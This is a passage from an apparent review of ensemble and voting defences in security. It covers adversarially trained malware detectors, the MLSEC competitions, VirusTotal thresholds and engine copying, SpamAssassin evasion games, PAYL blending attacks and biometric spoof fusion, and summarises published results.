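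Meng and colleagues used a randomly chosen member as their baseline, which hides from the attacker which member will classify a picture. Against one attack aimed at the undefended classifier, this baseline misclassified 52% of the altered pictures on average, while averaging the outputs of all 22 members reduced the error to 35%.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its system trains ten classifiers on different selections of features. For each query, it picks about a third of them at random and adds up their probabilities. It also adds random noise to the training data so that small changes to an input matter less.

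Their attacker sees only the verdicts and uses the search along feature directions that Nelson and colleagues developed. The attack always succeeded against a single classifier. Removing one part of the defence at a time gave these results:

| System | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full system | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.6% |
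| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

The random choice reduced the attack's success by only about three percentage points, so most of the protection came from other parts of the design. The random choice did more to slow the attacker. The full system took more queries to evade than the single classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the version without random choice.

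Even this modest benefit may be an overestimate. The search was designed for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, so one unlucky answer can send it in the wrong direction. An adaptive attacker could instead submit each input several times and use the most common answer. The result is also weak evidence about malware detectors, because the test data were only 600 artificial points with ten features each, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that real data may be more complex.

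### Combining members that already resist attack

The studies so far mostly combine members that are easy to fool individually. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, strengthened the members first, then tested whether combining them helped further. They used Android malware from two collections, Drebin and the more recent Androzoo, and described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission.

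Li and Li strengthened their networks by adversarial training, in which the developer alters malware to fool the network during training and teaches the network to recognise it. Most versions use one attack, but Li and Li ran four on each file and trained on whichever altered version fooled the network most.

A single network and two ensembles received this training. In the more varied ensemble, four members each also trained on a different attack, and a fifth also trained on unaltered files. Both ensembles added up their members' scores using weights learned during training, rather than taking a vote, so a member's influence depended on both its weight and how extreme its score was.

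Li and Li then ran 26 attacks. Ten used the network's internals to calculate which features to change. Others imitated harmless apps, disguised the code with standard tools or targeted a different network and relied on transfer. The strongest combined several methods, kept the most effective result and started again from there, for up to five rounds. These are some of the detection rates on 800 malicious apps from each collection:

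| Collection and attack | Ordinary network | Hardened network | Hardened ensemble | More varied ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no attack | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Drebin, one method that changes few features | 0% | 90.1% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Drebin, imitation of 30 harmless apps | 10.6% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Drebin, strongest combined attack | 0% | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
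| Androzoo, no attack | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Androzoo, one method that changes few features | 22.6% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Androzoo, imitation of 30 harmless apps | 0% | 22.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Androzoo, strongest combined attack | 0.6% | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |

Adversarial training made by far the largest difference. On Drebin, it raised detection under the strongest attack from zero to 63%, but using an ensemble then lowered detection again. On Androzoo, the ensembles helped, but even the better one missed almost two-thirds of the altered malware.

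Li and Li concluded that an ensemble increases robustness when its members are already robust enough. They supported this with a theorem about the average squared error of the members' scores. If the members' errors are not negatively correlated, an ensemble of l members has an error of at least

e / l,

where e is the error of its best member. With five members, combining can at best reduce the error to a fifth of the best member's. This is a limit on how much an ensemble can help, and it does not guarantee any improvement. If attacks defeat the members badly, the ensemble's error can be as large as theirs.

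The results under the strongest attacks only loosely support the conclusion. The ensembles helped on Androzoo, where the single hardened network was weak, and did harm on Drebin, where that network was much stronger. Li and Li don't report each member's detection rate, so it is hard to tell whether the Androzoo members were more robust than the Drebin members.

Li and Li measured how closely ensemble members' scores moved together on altered Drebin malware. Under the strongest attack, the average correlation was 0.18 in the ordinary hardened ensemble and, unexpectedly, 0.39 in the ensemble designed to have more varied members. The second ensemble still detected more of that malware, so low correlation alone doesn't make an ensemble robust.

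This robustness came with more false alarms. The ordinary network flagged 0.3% of harmless Drebin apps, the hardened network 3.7%, and the two ensembles 5.0% and 3.7%. Per million harmless apps, that is about 3,200 false alarms for the ordinary network and at least 36,600 for each of the others. On Androzoo, the ensembles detected more malware under attack than the hardened network, but they also raised roughly twice as many false alarms, flagging 4.3% and 3.7% of harmless apps compared with 2.1%.

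Because the ensembles added up scores, these results also don't show how a vote of the same members would have done.

Li and Li sent 800 malicious apps to VirusTotal, before and after altering them to fool their more varied ensemble. Only about 1% of the originals triggered alarms from fewer than 24 of the more than 70 engines. After alteration, most triggered fewer than 25 alarms, too few for a majority. Every app still triggered at least one, so a veto would have caught them all. Kaspersky, ESET and F-Secure were barely affected, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many of the altered apps.

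However, the alterations broke many of the apps. Li and Li picked ten at random to run and excluded two whose originals did not work in their simulator. Of the other eight, only three still ran after alteration. Some of the evasions therefore involved apps that could no longer do any harm.

### A veto in open competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition avoided that problem by checking that altered malware still worked. It also let outsiders attack the detectors, so defenders did not have to imagine every way around their own systems. According to the organisers' account, CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), defenders first submitted working malware detectors, and attackers then tried to get altered malware past them.

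Only two defence entries were valid. The organisers added a third detector, based on the EMBER features, and gave every participant a copy. They chose malicious files that all three detectors caught at the start. The attackers could query the detectors but had a reason to make few queries, since the number of queries decided ties. A sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs, checked whether each altered file still behaved like the original.

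The winning defence was PEberus, described in *Against All Odds*. It combined several classification models with two other kinds of defence. One addressed differences between what a detector reads in a file and what the computer does with it. The other was stateful: it kept a record of earlier submissions so that it could detect somebody testing variants of the same file. PEberus flagged a file if any of its components did.

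The rules required a defence to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware while flagging at most 1% of harmless files, so this veto could not flag nearly everything. The combined false alarms of a veto's components have to stay within such a limit.

PEberus missed 23% of the attack files that the sandbox confirmed as working, while the other two detectors missed 58% and 94%. This is probably the most realistic evidence for a veto in this section, because independent attackers chose their own methods and the limit on false alarms meant that a defence could not succeed simply by flagging too many files.

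However, the average includes one team that evaded PEberus with all 50 of its samples. All the components that analysed the files used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The team hid the malicious content so that it appeared only when the program ran, so none of these components could detect it.

### Why fooling every member can cost no more than fooling one

With a veto, each new member is supposed to force the attacker to make another change. This happens only if different members require different changes. If all the members rely on the same evidence, one change that hides it evades them all, and adding a similar member makes evasion no harder.

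A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that a share s of altered files fall into a blind spot common to all n members, and that each member misses any other altered file with probability t, independently of the others. The veto then misses a share

s + (1 − s)tⁿ

of the altered files. If s is 10% and t is 40%, three members miss 15.8% and ten members miss 10.01%. Adding members removes the misses that they make separately, but the total never falls below 10%.

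An adaptive attacker does more damage than this average suggests, because they don't choose their changes at random. Once they find the blind spot, they can put every file into it, which in effect raises s to 100%, as it did for the team that evaded PEberus with all its samples.

Adding more classifiers that read the file in different ways would probably not have closed this gap. A classifier that ran the program and observed its behaviour might have closed it, but it could share other blind spots with the rest of the ensemble or introduce new ones. For example, malware can delay its harmful actions while it seems to be under observation.

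### What the competition leaves open

The competition compared whole systems, so PEberus's lead over the other two detectors doesn't measure the value of its veto. The detectors had different members, and PEberus also used a memory of earlier files. Some of its advantage may have come from secrecy, because the attackers had an exact copy of the EMBER detector to practise on, but PEberus was unknown to them.

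Nobody entered a version of PEberus that combined the same components by majority vote. At the same thresholds, that version could not have caught more of the submitted files than the veto did, but it would have raised fewer false alarms, so its designers could probably have made each component more sensitive while keeping the false-positive rate under 1%. A fair test would compare the two rules at the same false-positive rate and let attackers adapt to each.

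A scoring bug also made the system accept every altered file as valid during the last five days, even those that crashed. When the organisers corrected the results, the apparent winner of the attack track lost first place to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin. They had also built the other entry in the defence track, so they knew how one of the three detectors worked.

Five of the roughly 60 registered participants evaded at least one detector with working malware. With so few successful attackers, one team's good idea could change the evasion rates considerably.

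The organisers also uploaded ten of the original malicious files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of engines flagged them. An average of 62% flagged the versions that the winners had altered to evade the competition's detectors. When each original file was instead packed into a self-extracting archive, the average was 53%. Ordinary archiving software, which was not designed for evasion, was therefore more effective against these engines than an elaborate attack on known detectors.

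### The 2021 competition

The defences did better in 2021 than the year before. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), six malware detectors kept false positives below the 1% limit. Attackers made almost 90,000 submissions, and the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of them. For the first time, no attacker achieved a perfect score against the malware detectors.

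That percentage is not comparable with PEberus's 23% because it counts all submissions. An attacker who fails hundreds of times before finding a method that works adds hundreds of successes to the defence's record. The leading attackers still got between 25 and 32 malicious files past all six detectors. Ceschin and Botacin won again, this time in both tracks, with 196 evasions from only 600 queries across the six detectors.

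The organisers' announcement doesn't explain how each defence combined its members, so we can't credit the improvement to a voting rule. In *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera, the runner-up in both tracks, described his entry as defence in depth, which generally means several layers of protection. As in 2020, the best attackers had also built defences, and CUJO AI attributed part of their success to knowing their own systems well.

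## What do antivirus engines scanning the same files show?

VirusTotal scans each submitted file with dozens of commercial antivirus engines and reports how many flagged it. It does not decide whether the file is malicious, so the user has to choose how many flags are enough, and that choice is a k-of-n rule. If 34 of 72 engines flag a file, it counts as malicious under any threshold up to 34, but not under majority voting, which requires 37.

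According to *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, flags from one or two engines may be a mistake, but a file flagged by eight or more is far more likely to be malicious. Researchers have mostly chosen lower thresholds. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty counted a file as malicious if any single engine flagged it, which is a veto. Only four required at least half of the engines to agree.

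An engine may raise no alarm without having judged the file harmless. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) lists other outcomes, such as timing out or not supporting the file type. A fixed threshold ignores these cases, but a majority rule must specify whether such engines count towards n.

### How often combined engines caught everything

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the first large tests of combining these engines. It analysed the verdicts of 32 engines on 1,599 malware samples from 2008, which honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attacks) had collected over 178 days. The engines had scanned each sample daily for up to 30 days. The study excluded the six engines that missed malware more than 10% of the time and tested every combination of the other 26.

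No engine caught every sample on every day, although the best missed only about 3 in 10,000 scans. Many combinations did catch everything. In a later report on the same data, Bishop and colleagues added the figures for majority votes:

| Engines combined | Vetoes with no misses | Majority votes with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.6% | |
| 3 | 52.0% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 4.9% |
| 11 | 99.98% | 5.5% |
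| 15 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% |

The hardest case explains the last two rows. On at least one day, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same sample and the other 12 caught it. Any 15 engines must include one of those 12, so a veto of 15 always succeeds. A majority of 25 engines needs 13 alarms, but at most 12 engines would raise one.

Counting only perfect records understates how well majority voting did, because a combination that missed even one sample on one day counts as a failure. The average miss rates are closer, at roughly a tenth of a single engine's rate for a veto of two engines and roughly a fifth for a majority of three.

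In large ensembles, requiring a fixed two or three alarms worked better than requiring a majority. A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as engines are added, while a majority threshold rises by one alarm for every two engines added. Bishop and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb for these data, that requiring one more alarm takes about two more engines to keep the same chance of a perfect record.

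Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) had found in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* that 1,054 of the 1,599 samples were probably polymorphic, meaning that the malware rewrites itself each time it spreads. Those 1,054 fell into only 81 families. An engine that recognises one member of a family may well recognise the rest, so the 1,599 samples amount to far fewer separate tests.

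Gashi and colleagues also found that about half of the pairs drawn from the 14 strongest engines caught everything, but no pair drawn from the six weakest did. In some pairs, one engine missed everything its partner missed, so the pair caught no more than the partner alone.

### How much sooner a combination detects new malware

The engines in these tests relied on signatures, patterns that identify known malware. A new sample gets through until the vendor writes a signature for it, and Bishop and colleagues call this period the "at risk time". Under a k-of-n rule, this period ends when k vendors have responded, so under a veto, where k is 1, it ends when the fastest vendor responds. If five vendors take 1, 3, 8, 15 and 30 days, a veto protects the user after one day, a majority after eight and unanimity after 30.

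The gain depends on different vendors being fastest to detect different samples. Bishop and colleagues found that even among the hardest tenth of their samples, the engines differed in which samples they missed and how long they took to start detecting them.

Engines also lose detections. Gashi and colleagues found that one engine had, at least temporarily, stopped detecting 586 samples it had previously flagged. They suggest that vendors may withdraw a signature after it causes false alarms. A second engine can still detect the samples that the first one now misses.

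These results have two large limitations. The data contained no harmless files, so they cannot show how many false alarms a veto would raise. An engine that flagged every file would have scored perfectly, and so would any veto that included it. The samples were also ordinary malware that was spreading at the time, and nobody had built them to beat a combination of engines. Files altered to evade detection have sometimes been flagged by too few engines to form a majority.

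VirusTotal may also have improved the engines' results, because it shares submitted files with the vendors. Sending a sample there every day gave vendors a chance to write a signature sooner than they otherwise might have.

### A follow-up with newer malware

In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the test with 922 samples that honeypots collected in August 2012. They kept the best 35 of the 42 engines that VirusTotal ran at the time.

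The veto still helped, but less than before. Under 12% of pairs and under 24% of triples caught everything, about half the earlier shares. Combinations needed six engines, instead of three, before more than half of them caught everything. As many as 31 engines missed the same sample, so a veto needed 32 engines to be certain of catching everything.

Cukier and colleagues report that more than 34% of the majority votes with 27 or 29 engines had perfect records, up from less than 6% at any size in the earlier data. This is hard to reconcile with the sample that 31 engines missed. If only four of the 35 engines flagged it on some day, no majority vote of 27 or 29 engines could have caught it that day. The conflict may arise because VirusTotal did not always return a verdict from every engine, but the majority figures still need caution.

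This study had no harmless files either. Its results support using more than one engine, but they cannot show whether veto or majority voting is better.

### What a higher threshold costs in missed malware

Some evidence on false alarms comes from CloudAV, an earlier system that Bishop and colleagues describe. It ran on a university network for six months, sending programs from users' computers to a central service that scanned them with several engines. The service stored its verdicts, so it needed to scan each program only once.

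CloudAV's developers tested it on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. Extra engines improved detection most on the newest malware. On day-old samples, a single engine detected 52% on average and ten engines under a veto detected 88%. On the full year's samples, the figures were 82% and 98%.

The developers also collected 12 harmless files that had caused false alarms in real use, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools. They then raised the number of alarms required:

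| Alarms required | Malware detected | Harmless files still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 12 of 12 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 5 of 12 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 93.9% | None |

Requiring a second alarm removed seven of the 12 false alarms and lost about 100 of the 7,220 malware samples. Requiring four alarms removed all 12 false alarms and lost about 270 samples. This suggests that a threshold slightly above one can be a good compromise, at least when most false alarms come from a single engine.

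However, the table cannot give a false-positive rate for the veto. The developers chose the 12 files because at least one engine had flagged them, so the veto was bound to flag all 12.

### Giving expert engines more weight

A vote can also give some engines more influence than others. With a weight w for each engine, the system raises an alarm when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ T,

where each v is an engine's vote, as before, and T is the threshold. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary k-of-n rule. If every weight is at least T, it is a veto. In between, a few trusted engines can outvote many weaker ones.

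The argument for weighting votes is that engines specialise in different types of malware. In tests on samples from MalwareBazaar, a public malware repository, one engine flagged 89% of the spyware but less than 1% of the adware. Researchers therefore weighted each engine's vote by its past success with the type of malware it reported. In a test on samples that users had uploaded to the repository the same day in 2023, weighting raised the detection rate by about ten percentage points over an equal vote.

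All of those samples were malicious, so the experiment cannot show whether the weights favoured the engines that were right or just made the threshold easier to reach. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would settle this.

### How independent are the engines?

The engine count on VirusTotal overstates how many vendors are voting. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* counted 76 engines from 72 vendors, because four vendors supply two products each. Even engines from different vendors can vote almost identically.

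Zhu and colleagues measured this with 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on the same day in August 2018. They had 65 engines rescan every file daily for more than a year, then grouped engines whose verdicts changed in similar ways at similar times. Their strictest grouping put 16 engines into five groups:

- BitDefender, ESET-NOD32, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan;
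- Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines;
- three pairs with a common owner or shared technology, such as Avast and AVG.

Within the first group, a typical pair of engines had almost identical histories on 98% of the files. Some agreement is expected, because half of the files weren't flagged by any engine on the first day and two good engines should often agree. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure how often the engines make the same mistake. But the other 49 engines scanned the same files and matched one another less closely.

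Engines also seem to follow one another's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues counted how often an engine changed its verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit were especially likely to follow others. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites earlier work in which many engines followed a leading product, and describes copying verdicts as widespread in the industry.

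Timing alone cannot prove copying, because VirusTotal gives vendors the same files, and two of them may analyse a file separately and reach the same conclusion a few days apart. But shared technology, copying and shared information are all a problem for vote counting, because each can make several alarms depend on one piece of evidence.

### How many votes are left after copying?

A simple model shows how much copying could matter. Suppose that engines in the same group always vote alike, that different groups err independently and that all engines have the same error rate. If the groups contain s₁, s₂, … engines, the share of engines that err varies as much as it would with

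m = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

independent engines. Large groups reduce m sharply because the formula squares their sizes.

Zhu and colleagues' strict grouping gives five groups of 6, 4, 2, 2 and 2 engines, with 49 engines left ungrouped. The formula gives 65² / 113, or about 37 effective votes instead of 65. When they loosened the definition of similarity, 28 engines merged into one group and the other 37 stayed separate. If those 28 always voted the same way, there would be about five effective votes. They don't agree that closely, so five is too low, but 37 may be too high because the calculation treats all engines outside the five strict groups as independent.

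Under a veto, an engine that perfectly copies another changes nothing, because it flags exactly the files the original already flags. If the engines within each of the five strict groups were perfect copies, a veto of all 65 engines would behave like a veto of 54. But if the rule requires five alarms, one mistake shared by the six engines in the largest group is enough to flag a harmless file.

Engines that copy other engines' verdicts after a delay don't make the first alarm come earlier, so they don't speed up a veto. They do help a file reach a threshold of five or ten alarms sooner, but the extra alarms may not be independent evidence that the file is malicious.

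A defender can limit the problem by counting each group once. That requires checking the groups regularly, because vendors merge, license one another's technology and change products.

### Which thresholds give stable verdicts?

Antivirus engines often change their verdict on a file. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 2.6 million such changes, and more than two-thirds of these were part of a switch that soon reversed, often the next day. Most changes coincided with an update to the engine, but 15% happened with no recorded change of version or update date.

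The threshold determines how much these changes affect the combined verdict:

| Alarms required, out of 65 engines | Files whose combined verdict changed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%. The veto was unstable because one engine's temporary alarm could change the result for a file that no other engine flagged. Ignoring brief switches reduced the veto's share from 41.6% to 14.3%. Yet 104 of the 115 papers in the survey relied on a single scan.

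A stable verdict can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also built small sets of files they knew to be malicious or harmless. The malware was 120 disguised versions of four ransomware programs. When they compared these with 156 ordinary harmless programs, thresholds from 2 to 15 caught most of the malware with few false alarms.

The result was very different for 80 harmless programs disguised with the same tools, which legitimate companies also use to protect their code from copying. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of these programs, apparently because they treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware. For at least 95% of the alarms to be correct, the threshold had to be between about 45 and 55, and the vote then caught only about half of the malware.

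All 80 disguised programs came from two originals, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The experiment still shows that a vote can fail when many engines make the same mistake. Requiring ten alarms removes errors made by only a few engines, but not an error that twenty engines make for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues also tested nine engines that other researchers had singled out as reputable, and found it almost as difficult to avoid false alarms on the disguised programs without missing half of the malware. When all nine had to agree that a file was malicious, they missed about half of the malware even if the harmless files were ordinary programs.

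A threshold that works now may also stop working later. *Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal changes the engines it runs, so the meaning of a fixed number of alarms can gradually change. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* used 971,000 reports containing 97 different engines, but VirusTotal was running only 76 of them at the latest count. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that simple thresholds can still label Android apps accurately, but defenders need to recheck the thresholds.

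Recent work gives little support for very high thresholds. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that researchers rarely require as many as 40 alarms and cites evidence that such thresholds are ineffective. Many engines also miss much of the malware on some platforms. In a collection of 2.47 million malicious Android apps, *An Analysis of Android Malware* found that no two engines both flagged more than 52%.

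The number of alarms also depends heavily on the malware family. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection built from experts' technical reports, more than 42 engines flagged even the hardest samples of the Cookiethief family. Some samples of another family, Gigabud, triggered no alarms, so even a veto vote across every engine on VirusTotal would have missed them.

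## What have spam filters, intrusion detectors and other security systems shown?

Outside malware detection, the best-known voting systems are probably Snort, which inspects network packets, and SpamAssassin, which inspects email. Both are open-source programs that run a long list of tests on every input. A test can be as simple as a keyword search or as complex as a trained text classifier. Snort uses a veto, treating a packet as an attack if any test fires. SpamAssassin uses a weighted vote, with a score for each test. It adds up the scores of the tests that fire and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default.

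Suppose a message triggers three tests worth 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5 points, for a total of 5.8. The sender can get it through SpamAssassin by removing any one of the three triggers, but under Snort's rule would have to remove all three. However, a weak test worth half a point can't block a legitimate message in SpamAssassin unless other tests fire too, whereas in Snort it would raise an alarm every time it fired.

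### A game between spammer and filter

Biggio and colleagues asked whether adding tests makes security systems harder to evade. They found that earlier support for this idea rested on intuition and a few experiments. They adapted a game that Dalvi and colleagues devised in 2004. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker alters malicious inputs to get past it, and the defender responds by adding tests. The attacker knows every test and its score. The attacker gains g from each message that gets through, and alters a message only if doing so costs less than g.

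Biggio and colleagues assumed that lowering a message's total by one point costs the attacker one unit. If spam scores s and the threshold is t, the cheapest evasion costs

s − t.

If the filter's threshold is 5 and the spammer's gain from evading it is 5, the spammer alters only messages that score less than 10. If new tests add three points to a message that scored 8, the spammer has to lower its score by 6 points instead of 3, which is more than the gain justifies. New tests can also catch messages that the spammer has already altered, because their scores are just below the threshold and a few extra points push them over.

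This argument depends on the defender keeping the threshold and the old scores unchanged. New tests with positive scores then make false alarms more likely too, so the defender could get some of the benefit by lowering the threshold instead. Biggio and colleagues reply that well-trained tests should rarely push a legitimate message over the threshold. A test with a negative score, which counts as evidence that a message is legitimate, can even remove a false alarm, whereas under Snort's rule no additional test can cancel an alarm.

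They tried the game on 75,419 real messages that one mail server received between April and July 2007, two-thirds of them spam. They trained SpamAssassin's text classifier on the first 10,000 and used the rest for testing. The defender started with 119 tests and added 100 at a time, up to 619. The defender earned one point for each correct decision, lost one for each missed spam message and lost ten for each blocked legitimate message.

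The defender's average payoff generally rose as tests were added, even against an attacker who adapted to all of them. The attacker also gained less and less by adapting, because more of the spam took too much effort to alter. An attacker who had adapted only to the previous set of tests did worse. In the later rounds, this attacker would have been better off not altering the spam at all, since the new tests caught most of it anyway.

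In this experiment, Biggio and colleagues altered the tests' outputs directly instead of modifying real spam. They assumed that a spammer could write a message to match, which favours the attacker. They also assumed that each point takes the same effort to remove, which may favour the defender, because a real spammer might find one easy change that removes many points at once.

### Splitting one classifier into several

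A defender can divide the existing tests among several classifiers and combine the classifiers with a veto, instead of adding tests. To measure how hard a system is to evade, Biggio and colleagues used the average number of features an attacker must remove from a malicious message to get it through.

Splitting features between classifiers might make evasion harder. Suppose a spam message has six suspicious features and a single classifier flags anything with at least five. The attacker can evade it by removing two. If two classifiers instead check three features each, and either can raise an alarm when it finds two, the attacker has to remove four features to leave each classifier with only one. But the pair would also flag a legitimate message with just two suspicious features if the same classifier checks both, while the single classifier would pass it.

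The experiment compared one linear classifier with two veto ensembles, using the outputs of SpamAssassin's tests as features. The ensembles had three and eleven members, and each included SpamAssassin's text classifier as one member. The remaining 541 tests were split at random among the other members. Because false alarms accumulate under a veto, those members were trained to treat a false alarm as 1,000 times worse than a missed spam message, compared with 100 times for the single classifier.

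With no attack, the single classifier caught more spam and raised fewer false alarms than either ensemble. On a combined measure that weighted false alarms 100 times as heavily as misses, its error was between a third and a half of theirs. The ensembles did better under attack. When the attacker could remove one feature, they missed between 35% and 45% of the spam, while the single classifier missed about 70%. Evading an ensemble completely took up to twice as many removals as evading the single classifier.

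This is evidence that a veto over separate features makes evasion take more work, even for a simulated attacker who knew the whole system. It is less clear how much of the advantage came from splitting the features, because the ensembles had a higher false-positive rate, and a single classifier with its threshold lowered to match would also have been harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues didn't report that comparison. Even the ensembles missed more than a third of the spam after a single change, so a determined spammer would still have got through.

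### Attacks that imitate normal traffic

Some intrusion detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. They can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but an attacker can try to make malicious traffic look normal. PAYL, a detector from Columbia University, is vulnerable to this. Its simplest version counts how often each byte value occurs in a packet's contents, and a more detailed version counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. Fogla and colleagues designed what they called a polymorphic blending attack, which substitutes bytes and adds padding until these frequencies match those of normal traffic, while keeping the attack working.

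Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, tried to stop such attacks with a majority vote of 11 detectors. Each detector counts pairs of bytes separated by a different gap, from zero bytes for the first detector to ten for the last. Each learns a boundary around normal traffic, and the system raises an alarm when at least six detectors place a packet outside their boundaries.

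They trained the detectors on one day of requests to their department's web server in October 2004 and measured false alarms on about 1.3 million packets from four more days. They tested detection on 18 attacks, including one blending attack designed to evade the version of PAYL that counts pairs.

| Detector | False-positive rate when it caught 17 attacks | False-positive rate needed to catch all 18 |
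|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.02% |
| PAYL, pairs of bytes | 0.018% | Not reached, even at 11.3% |
| Majority vote of 11 | 0.004% | 0.49% |

Each system caught the blending attack last, if at all. On this server, a false-alarm rate of 0.004% means about 13 false alarms a day, which somebody could check. Catching the blending attack as well would have meant about 1,600 a day with the majority vote and about 13,000 with PAYL.

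Perdisci and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the system flagged at least one of its packets, and the blending attack had three packets. This is effectively a veto over packets, applied after the majority vote over detectors. It makes the share of attacks caught higher than the share of malicious packets flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.004%, for example, the system caught 17 of the 18 attacks but flagged 68.5% of their packets.

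The false alarms also show that the detectors' errors were strongly correlated. To reach the 0.49% rate, the researchers set each of the 11 detectors to reject 1% of its training packets. If each detector had independently flagged 1% of the test packets, a majority vote would have flagged about one packet in two billion, but it flagged roughly one in 200. A packet that looks odd at one spacing probably looks odd at most of the others.

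Perdisci and colleagues tested only one combination rule, majority voting. They did not test a veto and left averaging or multiplying scores for future work, so their results can't show that majority voting is the best rule for this task.

These results don't show that voting was necessary either, because one of the single detectors did even better. It used the same byte pairs and distance measure as PAYL but grouped the 65,536 possible pairs into ten clusters, and it caught all 18 attacks at a false-positive rate of around 0.1%. A majority vote of detectors using this distance measure did worse than the best of them alone. The researchers thought this was probably because the detectors were not diverse enough.

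Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because they expected an attacker to adapt easily to any single detector. To defeat the majority vote, an attacker has to fool six of the 11 detectors. The six with the smallest gaps span up to seven bytes, so an attacker could fool them by matching how often every seven-byte sequence occurs in normal traffic. By the same reasoning, evading a veto would mean matching the frequencies of 12-byte sequences. That sounds very hard, since the attack's inventors could only approximate a solution for pairs of bytes.

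The attacker only needs to match the frequencies of pairs at six different spacings, not of whole sequences. The experiment did not test such an attack. The blending attack was designed for PAYL, so the result shows that it transferred poorly to the ensemble, not that the ensemble would resist an attack designed for it.

Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues (2009) report in *McPAD* that a later system of this kind detected attacks carrying shellcode very accurately, even when the attacks changed their appearance and the false-positive rate was very low. Shellcode is the small program an intruder typically tries to run on a victim's computer. Against advanced blending attacks, they claim a relatively high detection rate only "in some cases". They also note that an intrusion detector may need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower before most of its alarms are useful, which agrees with Axelsson's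 calculation.

According to lecture slides from Stanford, McPAD's members can be combined by taking the minimum, maximum, mean or product of their scores, or by majority vote. A high score means that a packet looks normal, so the names work the opposite way from "max voting" in malware detection. Taking the minimum gives each member a veto, since one low score is enough to raise the alarm. Taking the maximum raises the alarm only if every member scores the packet as abnormal.

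### When the attacker wants to be accepted

An impostor using a biometric system tries to produce a match, whereas a malware author tries to avoid being flagged by any detector. If a system checks both face and fingerprint, "accept if either matches" is therefore the weak rule, since a single forgery gets the impostor in. If each failed check counts as an alarm, this rule rejects somebody only when the alarms are unanimous. The equivalent of a veto is "accept only if both match".

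Suppose that each check wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users, that their errors are independent, and that a perfect forgery does as well as the real trait:

| Rule | Impostors accepted, no forgery | Impostors accepted, one trait forged | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either matches | 1.99% | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| Accept only if both match | 0.01% | 0.98% | 3.96% |

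The strict rule costs more here in locked-out users, just as a veto costs more in false alarms.

Most of the research concerns rules that combine the two scores instead of counting matches. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju found that forging one trait could be enough to beat such a system, although many people had assumed that an impostor would have to forge every trait. They simulated an attacker with a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint but not of the face, and the rate of false acceptances rose sharply with two common ways of combining the scores.

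One of those rules, the likelihood ratio, shows how this happens. Write s₁ and s₂ for the fingerprint and face scores, G for a genuine user and I for an impostor. The system accepts the person if

p(s₁|G) p(s₂|G) / (p(s₁|I) p(s₂|I)) ≥ t,

where each p is the probability of seeing that score from that kind of person and t is the threshold. Suppose the fingerprint score is 1,000 times likelier to come from a genuine user, while the face score is 20 times likelier to come from an impostor. The ratio is then 50 in favour of accepting. A very good fingerprint can outweigh a clearly wrong face, because the rule assumes that impostors present their own fingers.

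If the probabilities are accurate and nobody forges anything, this rule rejects as few genuine users as any rule can at a given rate of false acceptances, but it proved very fragile under attack.

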